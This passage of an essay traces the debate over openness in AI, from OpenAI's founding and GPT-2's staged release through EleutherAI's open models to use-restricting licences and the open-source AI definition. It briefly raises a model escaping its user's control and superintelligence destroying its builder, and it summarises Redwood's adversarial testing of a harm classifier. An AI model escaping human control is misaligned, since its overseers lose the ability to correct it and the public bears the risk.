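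He gave openness more credit on the political problem, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He was unsure who would gain instead. Free algorithms give most influence to those who can afford the machines, such as governments and rich companies, if computing power is the bottleneck, but they help a small team if the last step is a clever idea that the team happens to think of. AI has so far been much closer to the first case, which makes the founders' hope of distributing it "evenly" look optimistic.

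Bostrom favoured partial openness, in which developers should let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise an organisation's plans and goals, even if they keep some of their code and discoveries private. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described disagreement both inside and outside the safety community about how open to be, and thought people had good reason to fear putting the power to create AGI into few hands. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applied Bostrom's worry about racing to OpenAI, arguing that it had become a credible competitor to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and that by publishing its results it was helping to create more competitors, some of which might care less about safety.

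### Sutskever's email

The founders had discussed this objection within weeks of starting. A correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. On 2 January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely accepted Alexander's reasoning in a message to Musk, Altman and their co-founder Greg Brockman. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous to build unsafe AI. Unlike Alexander, he specified that this person would need an "overwhelming amount of hardware".

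Sutskever wrote that it would make sense "to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails*.

OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in a post responding to Musk's lawsuit, to argue that Musk had never taken the mission to include open-sourcing AGI. The main text of the post ends the quotation at "science", but the fuller text in Willison (2024) continues with a parenthesis in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". This was the selfish motive Bostrom described. The email therefore contains both a sincere safety argument for later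 secrecy and a practical reason for openness in the meantime, neither of which the public had heard.

OpenAI soon had a financial reason to become less open as well. According to the same post, its leaders realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take computing power costing billions of dollars a year. They and Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company, but the others would not give Musk the majority stake and initial control he asked for, and he left in February 2018. In March 2019, a month after withholding GPT-2, OpenAI announced a company inside the nonprofit that could pay investors a limited return, according to its later timeline. A company that must repay investors has a motive to keep its best work to itself, even when the work is not dangerous.

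### What the lawsuit settled

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August. By the trial in spring 2026, his main claims were that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He cited openness as part of the founding mission he accused them of betraying.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything. The organisation's founding certificate had committed it to seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", which left its leaders considerable discretion. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, Altman said OpenAI removed the reference to open source in 2022 to avoid accelerating competitors' progress. That reason is consistent with both safety concerns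 about racing and ordinary commercial interests.

OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, as a for-profit. A lawyer for Microsoft, which Musk accused of aiding the breach, confronted him with a post from September 2020, when OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3. Musk had written that the deal seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He testified that Altman later reassured him, according to The Mendocino Voice.

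The post's date mattered because the jury had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the nine jurors decided that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted their finding and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reported. She had twice declined to dismiss the case on those grounds before trial. Musk had argued that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when a Microsoft investment in 2023 removed the limit on profits. Daily Journal reports that she considered this a dispute of fact for the jury. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

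The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission, as the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) emphasised in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. The documents are more informative than the judgment. They show that Musk had accepted in writing that OpenAI would be less open, which weakens his complaint on that point. Even so, Altman had told the public in 2015 that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone".

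### The Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI announced its change of policy in a Charter published in April 2018. It was still publishing most of its AI research, but its leaders now expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". They also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important, much as Bostrom had recommended. The Charter also addressed his worry about races. If a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and help.

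OpenAI first acted on the Charter's statement about publishing less when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages. Given a few opening sentences, it could continue them in the same style for several paragraphs. In the best-known example, OpenAI supplied the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 added an invented scientist with quotations. OpenAI had chosen that sample from ten attempts.

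OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-1 in June 2018. For its successor, GPT-2, OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. Its staff feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. They described the decision as an experiment and were not sure it was right. They knew that other laboratories could reproduce the model, so they hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion of what AI researchers should publish.

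They then released larger versions in steps, an approach they called staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the largest model released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published the paper and withheld three larger models |
| May | 355 million | Offered the larger models to selected research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months |
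| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Released a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI and its partners tried to measure the danger. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI's staff took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what people could already download. This was an early example of reasoning about what later writers called marginal risk.

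Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detection tool recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI did not consider this accurate enough to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone was doing it.

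These results justified the final release better than the original fear. A credibility score measures how believable readers find a text, but it is little evidence of whether a spammer would find the program worth using. The lack of observed misuse offered only limited reassurance, because for most of the period only the smaller versions were available and nobody could monitor how people used their copies.

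Many machine-learning researchers had objected from the start to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing the reproduction of its results. Others complained that the decision would hurt university researchers most, since a well-funded propagandist could train a similar model. Hugh Zhang wrote in the online magazine The Gradient that people had learned to distrust photographs because they knew how easily anyone could alter them with Photoshop. He thought wide access to text generators like GPT-2 would teach them the same caution about writing.

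OpenAI's defenders answered that researchers needed to practise withholding a model before they built a dangerous one. They thought GPT-2 was useful for this because it was fairly harmless, and withholding it by mistake would delay its release by only a few months. They had some encouragement by August, when OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2 and none had yet published a full-sized copy. Connor Leahy, a student who had tried to copy it, decided that summer not to release his version. But restraint depended on the agreement of everyone able to copy the model, and two days after OpenAI's August report, two recent graduates of Brown University released a replica of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

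Alexander had hoped in 2015 that OpenAI would have "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Staged release was such a process, and it ended with OpenAI publishing GPT-2's weights. OpenAI then withheld GPT-3's weights and sold access to the model. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* attributes the industry's move towards closed models at least partly to the profits that scarcity makes possible. A paid service also lets a company monitor users and cut off some of them, so selling access both served OpenAI's commercial interest and fit its safety argument. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

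## EleutherAI: open models built for safety research, 2019–2023

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who built language models and published the weights. Many of them were worried about advanced AI and thought independent researchers could not help make it safe without models whose internals they could study. In 2019, one founder, Connor Leahy, had been involved in an argument about releasing models when he tried to replicate GPT-2 while OpenAI was still publishing it in stages.

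### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

In June 2019 Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later described this as "deliberate defiance" of OpenAI's strategy. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, reports that Leahy said he distrusted authority, saw OpenAI as "a big entity that's hoarding information", and thought it had made the model more enticing by treating it as dangerous.

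He spent about 200 hours on the project, using programming tools that were new to him. He estimated that the code OpenAI had already published gave him 80% of what he needed. Computing power was harder to get, and he had nearly given up when Google's staff offered him free use of larger machines. He valued the computing he used at about $43,000. Another student who copied GPT-2 told Shevlane that Google had a commercial motive, since it wanted published papers to show how much easier such models were to train on its chips. OpenAI's plan therefore depended on a cloud company's marketing decisions as well as other researchers' restraint.

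Leahy emailed OpenAI when he made his announcement and by the next day was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, mentioning Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried but still inclined to publish.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, who did not think that releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm but worried about the precedent. Shlegeris argued that a laboratory that one day built something dangerous would need time to make it safe, and would be less likely to take that time if others mocked or undercut anyone who hesitated. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his copy private. He told Shevlane that the prevailing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem.

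The copy turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's model, so his decision to withhold it kept little from the public. But his reason for that decision did not depend on the copy's quality.

### From a joke to GPT-NeoX

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It then offered access to the model as a service. Leahy suggested on a chat server that it would be fun to build a similar model, and someone answered, "this but unironically" (EleutherAI, 2021). That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a separate server for the project, and its members soon named the group EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty.

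In a podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy explained that a large model needs text, engineering skill and computing power, of which computing power was the scarcest. The volunteers first used Google chips that Leahy could still access from his GPT-2 project. In January 2021 they announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted help testing its hardware. CoreWeave would provide processors, the volunteers would publish the weights, and neither would pay the other.

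OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the group assembled its own, the Pile. It combined filtered web pages with Wikipedia, medical papers and other sources, and contained more scientific and technical writing than similar datasets.

| Date | Release | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2021 | The Pile | About 800 gigabytes of text |
| 21 March 2021 | GPT-Neo | Two models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights |
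| June 2021 | GPT-J | 6 billion weights |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion weights |
| 2023 | Pythia | A family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights |

The GPT-Neo models had sat on members' hard drives for months because nobody expected much interest in such small models. Stella Biderman, who later became EleutherAI's executive director, told a forum convened by US senator Chuck Schumer that three of the group's models had each been the largest open-source language model at its release. She said the founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had held back research into the capabilities, limitations and biases of models like it.

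The volunteers never built the copy of GPT-3 they had planned. A worldwide shortage of processors slowed them down, and in 2022 Meta and an international collaboration called BigScience both released models of about GPT-3's size.

### Why release a model you worry about?

In 2019, Leahy accepted that researchers should respect a laboratory's caution. A year later, he was helping to reproduce another model that the same laboratory had withheld. EleutherAI defended the project in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a post that InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy.

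EleutherAI mainly argued that some safety research requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that produce its output. Customers of a paid service see only the output, but interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, need to read and alter the weights. GPT-2 was not always large enough for this research, because some abilities appear only in larger models. Since GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, the group was confident that models of its size were not "world-endingly dangerous", and it wanted to study them before someone built a model that was.

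Cost was also a factor. Leahy described this to the Open Source Initiative as an "arbitrage opportunity", in which EleutherAI could pay once to train a model that many researchers with little money could experiment on.

The group also thought that secrecy would achieve very little. It claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. EleutherAI listed six other large models that developers in the United States, China and South Korea had announced, and argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build one, a hostile government certainly could. The group added in its post that selling access let a company claim to be helping safety while giving up almost nothing, and that troll farms carried on as before. In its first-year history, it wrote that profit-making companies have reasons to play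 down risks and discourage outsiders from looking for them.

The 99% figure is a guess, and so is the same post's claim that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do more than 99% of the harm. The second guess fits state propaganda better than cheaper kinds of abuse, because a government can train its own model and someone who wants fake nude pictures of an acquaintance cannot. EleutherAI lists Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, among the projects its members started or contributed to. Users could easily remove the program's safety filter, and some used it to make people in photographs appear nude.

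A researcher's need for weights also does not mean that everyone should have them. In May 2019 Rowan Zellers and colleagues in Seattle built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that was designed to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. At first they gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. Shevlane found the vetting very weak, since Zellers mostly searched for the applicant's name on Google. The team published the model that September. Stricter checks might have kept out propagandists more effectively, but they would also have excluded many of EleutherAI's volunteers, who had no university post or qualifications in the field.

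### The spread of capability

Critics in the safety community feared that open releases would help more people build powerful AI and would make developers hurry. *Publication decisions for large language models* measures such effects by estimating how much sooner others could have matched GPT-3 with more help. If OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months earlier, with a plausible range of one to six months. Meta would have saved only about two weeks on its own model, because its engineering team was larger and more experienced. The lack of a large dataset delayed EleutherAI by roughly another four weeks.

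These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that open code and data help small teams much more than large companies. EleutherAI published its code and data along with its weights, so it probably made the next small team's work easier. Large companies also used its work, as when Meta's researchers trained the first LLaMA model partly on data from the Pile. *Publication decisions for large language models* also argues that publishing weights speeds up progress on particular tasks.

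Leahy has called it hindsight to accuse EleutherAI of accelerating AI development. In his view, staff at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind understood the importance of scale well before EleutherAI drew attention to it, and only people in AI safety had missed it. The dates support him on the leading laboratories, which had little to learn from GPT-NeoX-20B because it came out nearly two years after the GPT-3 paper and had about a ninth as many weights. His argument does not address the concern about EleutherAI's effect on everyone else.

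### What researchers did with the models

Leahy remembers safety researchers asking him to name three experiments that needed this exact model, and telling him to use GPT-2 instead. He disagreed because he thought people learn a great deal from building and examining a system before they know what they are looking for.

Researchers in David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University soon ran some of the experiments, using GPT-J and GPT-2 to find out where a language model stores facts. They gave a model a sentence about a landmark and scrambled its internal representation of the landmark's name, so that it no longer produced the correct city. They then restored the original internal values a few at a time until the correct answer returned, to identify which parts of the model mattered. By changing weights in one of those parts, they could make the model place the landmark in a different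 city. Nobody could have done this through a service that returned only text. Much of it was possible on GPT-2, though, as Leahy's critics had said. GPT-J let the researchers check that the method still worked on a model four times as large.

Shlegeris, who had talked Leahy out of publishing an earlier model, had by then helped to found Redwood Research, a safety organisation that used EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to continue pieces of fiction and trained a second program to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. They then searched for passages that the second program wrongly accepted, and trained it further on those.

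Pythia is the strongest case of an EleutherAI release making new research possible. EleutherAI released copies of each Pythia model saved at many points during training, along with a record of the order of its training data. Researchers can therefore see when an ability appears and what data the model had been trained on by then, which they cannot do with a finished model alone. The Bau and Redwood studies show that safety researchers wanted open models and learned from them, but not that the results have made any advanced system safer. EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and over 200 research papers. The download figure does not show whether releasing the models helped safety, because it counts downloads for any purpose, including safety research, commercial use and spam.

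EleutherAI also brought people into AI safety. Leahy says that five core members changed jobs because of the group, and four of them went to work on AI alignment. One engineer wrote in EleutherAI's anniversary post that the group had led him to think seriously about AI safety for the first time. Leahy has said that publishing GPT-J may still have been a mistake, although he doesn't think it was.

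### What EleutherAI kept back, and Conjecture

EleutherAI never promised to publish everything. In its 2021 post, the group ruled out releasing a model with a quadrillion weights because nobody could know what it might do. Leahy later wrote in a LessWrong comment that under his leadership EleutherAI had released nothing that would advance the most capable AI, and had delayed or withheld several discoveries because they might be dangerous. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning. Leahy says EleutherAI found this before anyone else and kept it quiet for a time. Google researchers published the technique in January 2022, so EleutherAI's secrecy can have delayed its spread only for a limited time.

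By late 2021 Leahy was frustrated with volunteers, who enjoyed research but seldom wanted to spend their evenings fixing bugs. In 2022 he, Black and others founded Conjecture, a London company that would work on alignment, funded partly by selling products. Its research was private by default, a rule Leahy compared to a seat belt. He expected to publish most of the company's interpretability work, but he thought that someone trying to make a model safer might accidentally find a way to make it five times more efficient, and that nobody could undo the release of such a finding. He also wanted staff to be able to argue for secrecy without harming their careers, much as he had wanted for the whole field in 2019.

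Leahy wrote in the LessWrong comment that Conjecture did not reflect a deep change in his beliefs, since EleutherAI had always decided case by case. His principle may have stayed the same, but the default had changed from working in public to working in private. EleutherAI's members worked on a public server and held back only dangerous ideas, while Conjecture's staff kept their work private unless they judged an idea safe to share.

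His later campaigning went beyond release decisions. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026) reports that by August 2026 he wanted every country to outlaw superintelligence, because he believed it would destroy whoever built it. On this view, keeping the weights secret is not enough, since the developer would be in danger too. *Superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, also calls for a ban.

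EleutherAI carried on without him. In early 2023 it became a non-profit institute, with money from companies including Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion. Large open models were no longer rare, and the institute turned more towards studying them. Some of its 15 full- and part-time staff now develop safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, including the method of filtering training data in the study *Deep Ignorance*. The institute also runs a programme on safer training for open-weight models with the safety organisation FAR.AI. In July 2026 EleutherAI and OpenAI both signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter asking policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely.

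## Licences that restrict use, and the dispute over what counts as open-source AI

A developer could compromise between OpenAI's secrecy and EleutherAI's free downloads by publishing a model's weights under a licence that forbade harmful uses. The developers of the multilingual language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both tried this in 2022. Open-source advocates would not call these models open source, because their definition rules out any limit on what people use a program for. Safety researchers had little reason to be satisfied either, since someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to obey a licence.

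### Conditions instead of secrecy

Researchers and lawyers first proposed Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, in 2018, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued that such licences would be legally enforceable, unlike the ethical guidelines for AI that many companies had published. It also argued that licensing a model would be less extreme than withholding it, which OpenAI had done with GPT-2 because of its fears about the model.

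They took some of their sample clauses from the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI, a statement of ethical principles. Under one principle, AI must not imitate a person's appearance or voice to damage their reputation, and they rewrote this as a promise by the user not to do so. They based other clauses on a model's known weaknesses. A photo-captioning program always produces a caption, even for a kind of object that was not in its training data, so they suggested that its licence forbid using it to identify things for visually impaired people.

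The licences came mainly from AI ethics, not from research on existential risk. BigScience's (2022) licence for BLOOM mentions racial discrimination, the treatment of sensitive information and the small number of companies able to build such models. Stable Diffusion's licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), followed three months later and was almost the same. It bans any use that breaks the law, exploits minors, harasses people or spreads false information to harm others. It also bans medical advice and predictions that a person will commit a crime. The list of banned uses does not mention weapons or loss of control.

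The restrictions also apply to modified versions of the model. A company that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to draw furniture may sell the new version under its own licence, but that licence must contain the same bans as an "enforceable provision", and the company must require its customers to comply. The same applies if the company offers the model only through a website. The licence counts distilled models as derivatives, so a developer cannot avoid the restrictions by training a new model on images that Stable Diffusion generates. The GNU General Public License also passes its terms on to modified versions, but it does so to preserve users' freedoms.

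Another clause is meant to address the fact that nobody can recall published weights. The licensor reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A lawyer writing for the software company Sonar called this "in some ways the most radical clause in the license", because it gives an outsider control over a running system. But the clause creates only a legal duty, since CompVis had no technical means of reaching a copy on someone's own computer.

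On Hugging Face, the number of models under RAIL terms rose from 209 in September 2022 to 41,700 in January 2024, when they made up 24% of all models with a licence. Some of this growth came from modified versions of Stable Diffusion, whose publishers had to keep the restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share had fallen to 12.1% by May 2025, against 61.5% for standard open-source licences, but still describes adoption as increasing. The number of restricted models probably did rise, but most newly licensed models carried other terms.

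### Why these licences fail the Open Source Definition

To count as open source, a licence must meet every clause of the Open Source Definition, however good the reasons for its restrictions. Five clauses matter most for Stable Diffusion's licence.

| Clause of the definition | Terms of Stable Diffusion's licence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anyone may sell or give away copies | Allows both and charges no royalty | Passes |
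| 3. Anyone may modify the work and share the result | Allows both if the bans stay attached | Passes |
| 5. No discrimination against persons or groups | Excludes nobody by name | Probably passes |
| 6. No discrimination against fields of endeavour | Bans medical advice and some uses in policing, immigration and asylum | Fails |
| 7. Every recipient gets the same rights without signing a further licence | Makes distributors bind their users to the bans | Doubtful |

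Clause 6 dates from an earlier attempt to write ethics into a licence. In *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The "Hippocratic License" Can't Work*, Bruce Perens, who drafted the definition's rules against discrimination, recalls that the University of California had barred the South African police from using SPICE, a circuit simulator. By the time Perens read the licence, apartheid was over and the force had Black officers, but the ban still applied. The police had no use for a circuit simulator anyway, so the ban's only effect had been to make the program non-free.

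Perens told this story in September 2019, during a quarrel over "ethical source" licences. The software company Chef had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had separated migrant children from their parents. When the engineer Seth Vargo found out, he took down a free program that Chef's customers relied on. Chef soon restored it from a copy, as any open-source licence allowed. It later gave in to protests and agreed not to renew the contract. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke then wrote the Hippocratic License, which added a ban on knowingly harming "underprivileged individuals or groups" to a standard open-source licence.

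The Open Source Initiative (OSI) said this was not open source. Ehmke replied that the fault lay with open source, which "prohibits us from protecting our labor from use by organizations like ICE", according to It's FOSS's *The Great Open Source Divide*. The OSI accepts that consequence in its advice to programmers, which Civil Software Licenses, a project that disagrees with it, quotes as "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

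Perens sympathised with Ehmke's aims but thought one sentence in a copyright licence could not substitute for criminal and civil law. He also found the sentence self-contradictory, because even a just war, such as the one his father went to Europe to fight against the Nazis, leaves its losers underprivileged. Within weeks Ehmke had a more precise version, which defined harm by reference to the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as Boing Boing's *The Hippocratic License* (2019) reported. The following March she argued on an OSI mailing list that the licence did not discriminate against any group or field, since it banned only human rights violations.

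This answer works better for clause 5 than for clause 6. A ban on torture excludes no profession that anyone wants to protect, but many bans on an activity also shut out a field, and a ban aimed at bad uses can block good ones. BLOOM's licence, for instance, forbids publishing the model's text without saying that a machine wrote it. When BigScience invited comments in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that this would outlaw work on hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, since a disclaimer would give the hidden message away. Such work may one day help people evade censorship.

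### Who would enforce the terms?

Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that a model's owner would have to sue people who broke its licence. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, tested the wording on an imagined case in which BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and a stranger uses the company's version to harass someone online. He could not tell from the licence whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company had to. He thought a stronger licence would let victims sue and require downstream developers to enforce the bans.

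It is also uncertain whether anyone needs a licence for weights at all. Copyright covers what people create, and a training program sets the weights automatically. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that weights are probably functional objects outside copyright. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that no court has settled the question. If weights are outside copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract law, which generally binds only people who have agreed to the terms. Someone who gets the file from a friend may have agreed to nothing. Open-source licences for weights have the same weakness, but it matters less because people who don't need permission lose little if the permission is void.

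Even a valid licence would affect some users far more than others. Sonar's lawyer expected the ban on medical advice to have some effect, because hospitals and makers of medical devices employ people to check such terms. He thought the ban on harassment would be "completely ineffective", because serial harassers do not read licences. Mitchell was a little more hopeful, since a credible threat of a lawsuit can deter people whom a court could find and punish. But he noted that lawyers cost money and can recover only what the offender has.

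The owner has to discover misuse before suing anyone over it. Existing tools can search published code for a licensed component, but they are much worse at showing what someone does with it. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking compliance were "severely lacking", and suggested hidden marks in a model's output as one way to trace it. Their counts of licensed models measure how many developers adopted the terms, but are little evidence of how many users obey them. People used Stable Diffusion, for example, to make fake nude pictures despite its ban on harassment.

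These licences have the most influence over organisations that were already fairly likely to behave responsibly. That is a reasonable aim for someone worried about biased software in a hospital or an asylum office, but the licences offer almost no protection against a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, and none against a model that escapes its user's control.

### Meta's Llama licence

Meta brought use restrictions to a much larger audience with Llama 2, a family of language models it released in July 2023. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in his announcement that "Open source drives innovation", but Fortune (2023) noted two commercial terms in the licence. Users could not improve other large language models with Llama 2, and any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse.

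The limit applies only to companies that had more than 700 million users in the calendar month before the model's release. A start-up that passes that number later is unaffected, so the clause applies to a handful of companies that were already huge, most of them Meta's rivals. It has no obvious connection with safety. Meta also attached an acceptable-use policy, which partly overlaps with BLOOM's list and adds military and nuclear applications.

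The OSI replied in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The user limit discriminates against some organisations, which breaks clause 5, and the use policy breaks clause 6. The OSI pointed out that the policy banned work on critical infrastructure and controlled substances, though some of that work might greatly benefit society. Nobody could have predicted that Linux would end up in medical devices and rockets. Even a rule that users must obey the law worried the OSI, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

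The Free Software Foundation, which Richard Stallman founded, later reached a similar verdict on Llama 3.1 and told people not to use its licence or any software released under it. According to Slashdot's *Meta's License for Its Llama 3.1 AI Model*, the foundation complained that the licence gave Meta powers that belong to elected legislatures. The Decoder reported that EleutherAI praised Llama 2's licence as Meta's most permissive yet but said it was "extremely sad" to see Meta spread misinformation about it. In The Regulatory Review, a critic of open-source AI made the same point about the open-source label and argued that AI's dangers call for more regulation.

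Critics call this practice "open washing", meaning the use of open source's good name to promote something with fewer freedoms. The charge is stronger against Meta than against BigScience. The RAIL initiative reserves the name "OpenRAIL" for licences that restrict harmful uses but otherwise let anyone use, change and share the model. The name includes "open" but also indicates that use is restricted. Meta used the term "open source" for a licence that also protected its business. The label can bring legal advantages too, since the EU's AI Act treats some open-source models more leniently.

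With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta dropped the ban on using its models to improve others and asked only that developers put "Llama" in the new model's name. It kept the user limit and the use policy. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the OSI complained that the Llama 3 licences even excluded people in the European Union. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has a somewhat narrower exclusion. It denies people and companies based in the EU rights to models that handle images as well as text, but lets them use products that other companies build on those models.

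### The Open Source AI Definition

It was easier to reject Meta's licence than to define open-source AI. The Open Source Definition requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", but it was unclear which parts of a model that would cover. The OSI began a series of public events on the question in 2023, partly in response to the spread of RAIL licences, and published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

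The OSI's new definition keeps the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so it excludes both Llama and BLOOM. It requires the weights and the code used to train and run the system. For the training data, it requires only information detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers should share the data where they can, but a developer who may lawfully train on a text may have no right to republish it, and publishing medical records would expose patients. If the OSI had required the data itself, a hospital could never have made an open-source model from its own records.

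The Free Software Foundation took a stricter position that month. It would call a machine-learning application free only if the training data and the scripts that process it also gave users the four freedoms. It accepted that a developer might have good moral reasons to keep medical records private, and that using a model trained on them might be excusable, but it would still call the application non-free. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free-software licences in court, wrote that the OSI's definition eroded the meaning of open source. Advocates of open data also made the practical objection that outsiders cannot check a developer's description of its training data without seeing the data.

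Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a model's source. Developers who want to change a finished model almost always fine-tune the weights instead of training it again. From their perspective, the weights are the preferred form for making changes, and the data is a useful extra. But people need the data if they want to find out whether a model learned a political bias from its training text, or to build a version without that text. The OSI's compromise serves the first group well, but it serves the second only if the developer's description is good enough to rebuild the dataset, which may be impossible when the original text was private.

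Some critics also blamed the new definition for confusion about Llama. The OSI correctly answered that Meta had been misusing the term "open source" since before the definition existed. It added that Llama fails the original Open Source Definition, regardless of the new one.

### Changing terms in 2026

Developers have since adopted both stricter and looser licences, sometimes within one family of models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 under what it called an MIT licence, the name of a well-known open-source licence, but RedMonk does not consider its terms open source. Moonshot chose stricter terms for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Alibaba released a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache, a standard open-source licence, but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-weight version. Google attached a list of prohibited uses to its early Gemma models but dropped such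 restrictions for Gemma 4.

Alibaba's tighter terms apply to the larger and more valuable model and restrict commercial use, so they look more like an attempt to recover training costs than a safety measure. A developer who chooses the Apache licence cannot add a list of banned uses later. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds that the licence cannot limit what later users do, because it grants broad rights without conditions on use.

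Some lawyers prefer a licence written for models from the start. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports Linux and other open projects, asked the OSI to approve one called OpenMDW-1.1. Nvidia already used it for 19 models. By September the discussion had passed 90 messages, and RedMonk thought objections to the licence's definitions might prevent its approval.

A model with an approved licence may still not count as open source. Half of the ten most-used open models in a 2026 survey by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, have OSI-approved licences. But the OSI warned in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that these models may not meet its definition of open-source AI, because their developers may have withheld the training code and all information about the data. It added that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, so a few developers'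 undisclosed choices affect many products.

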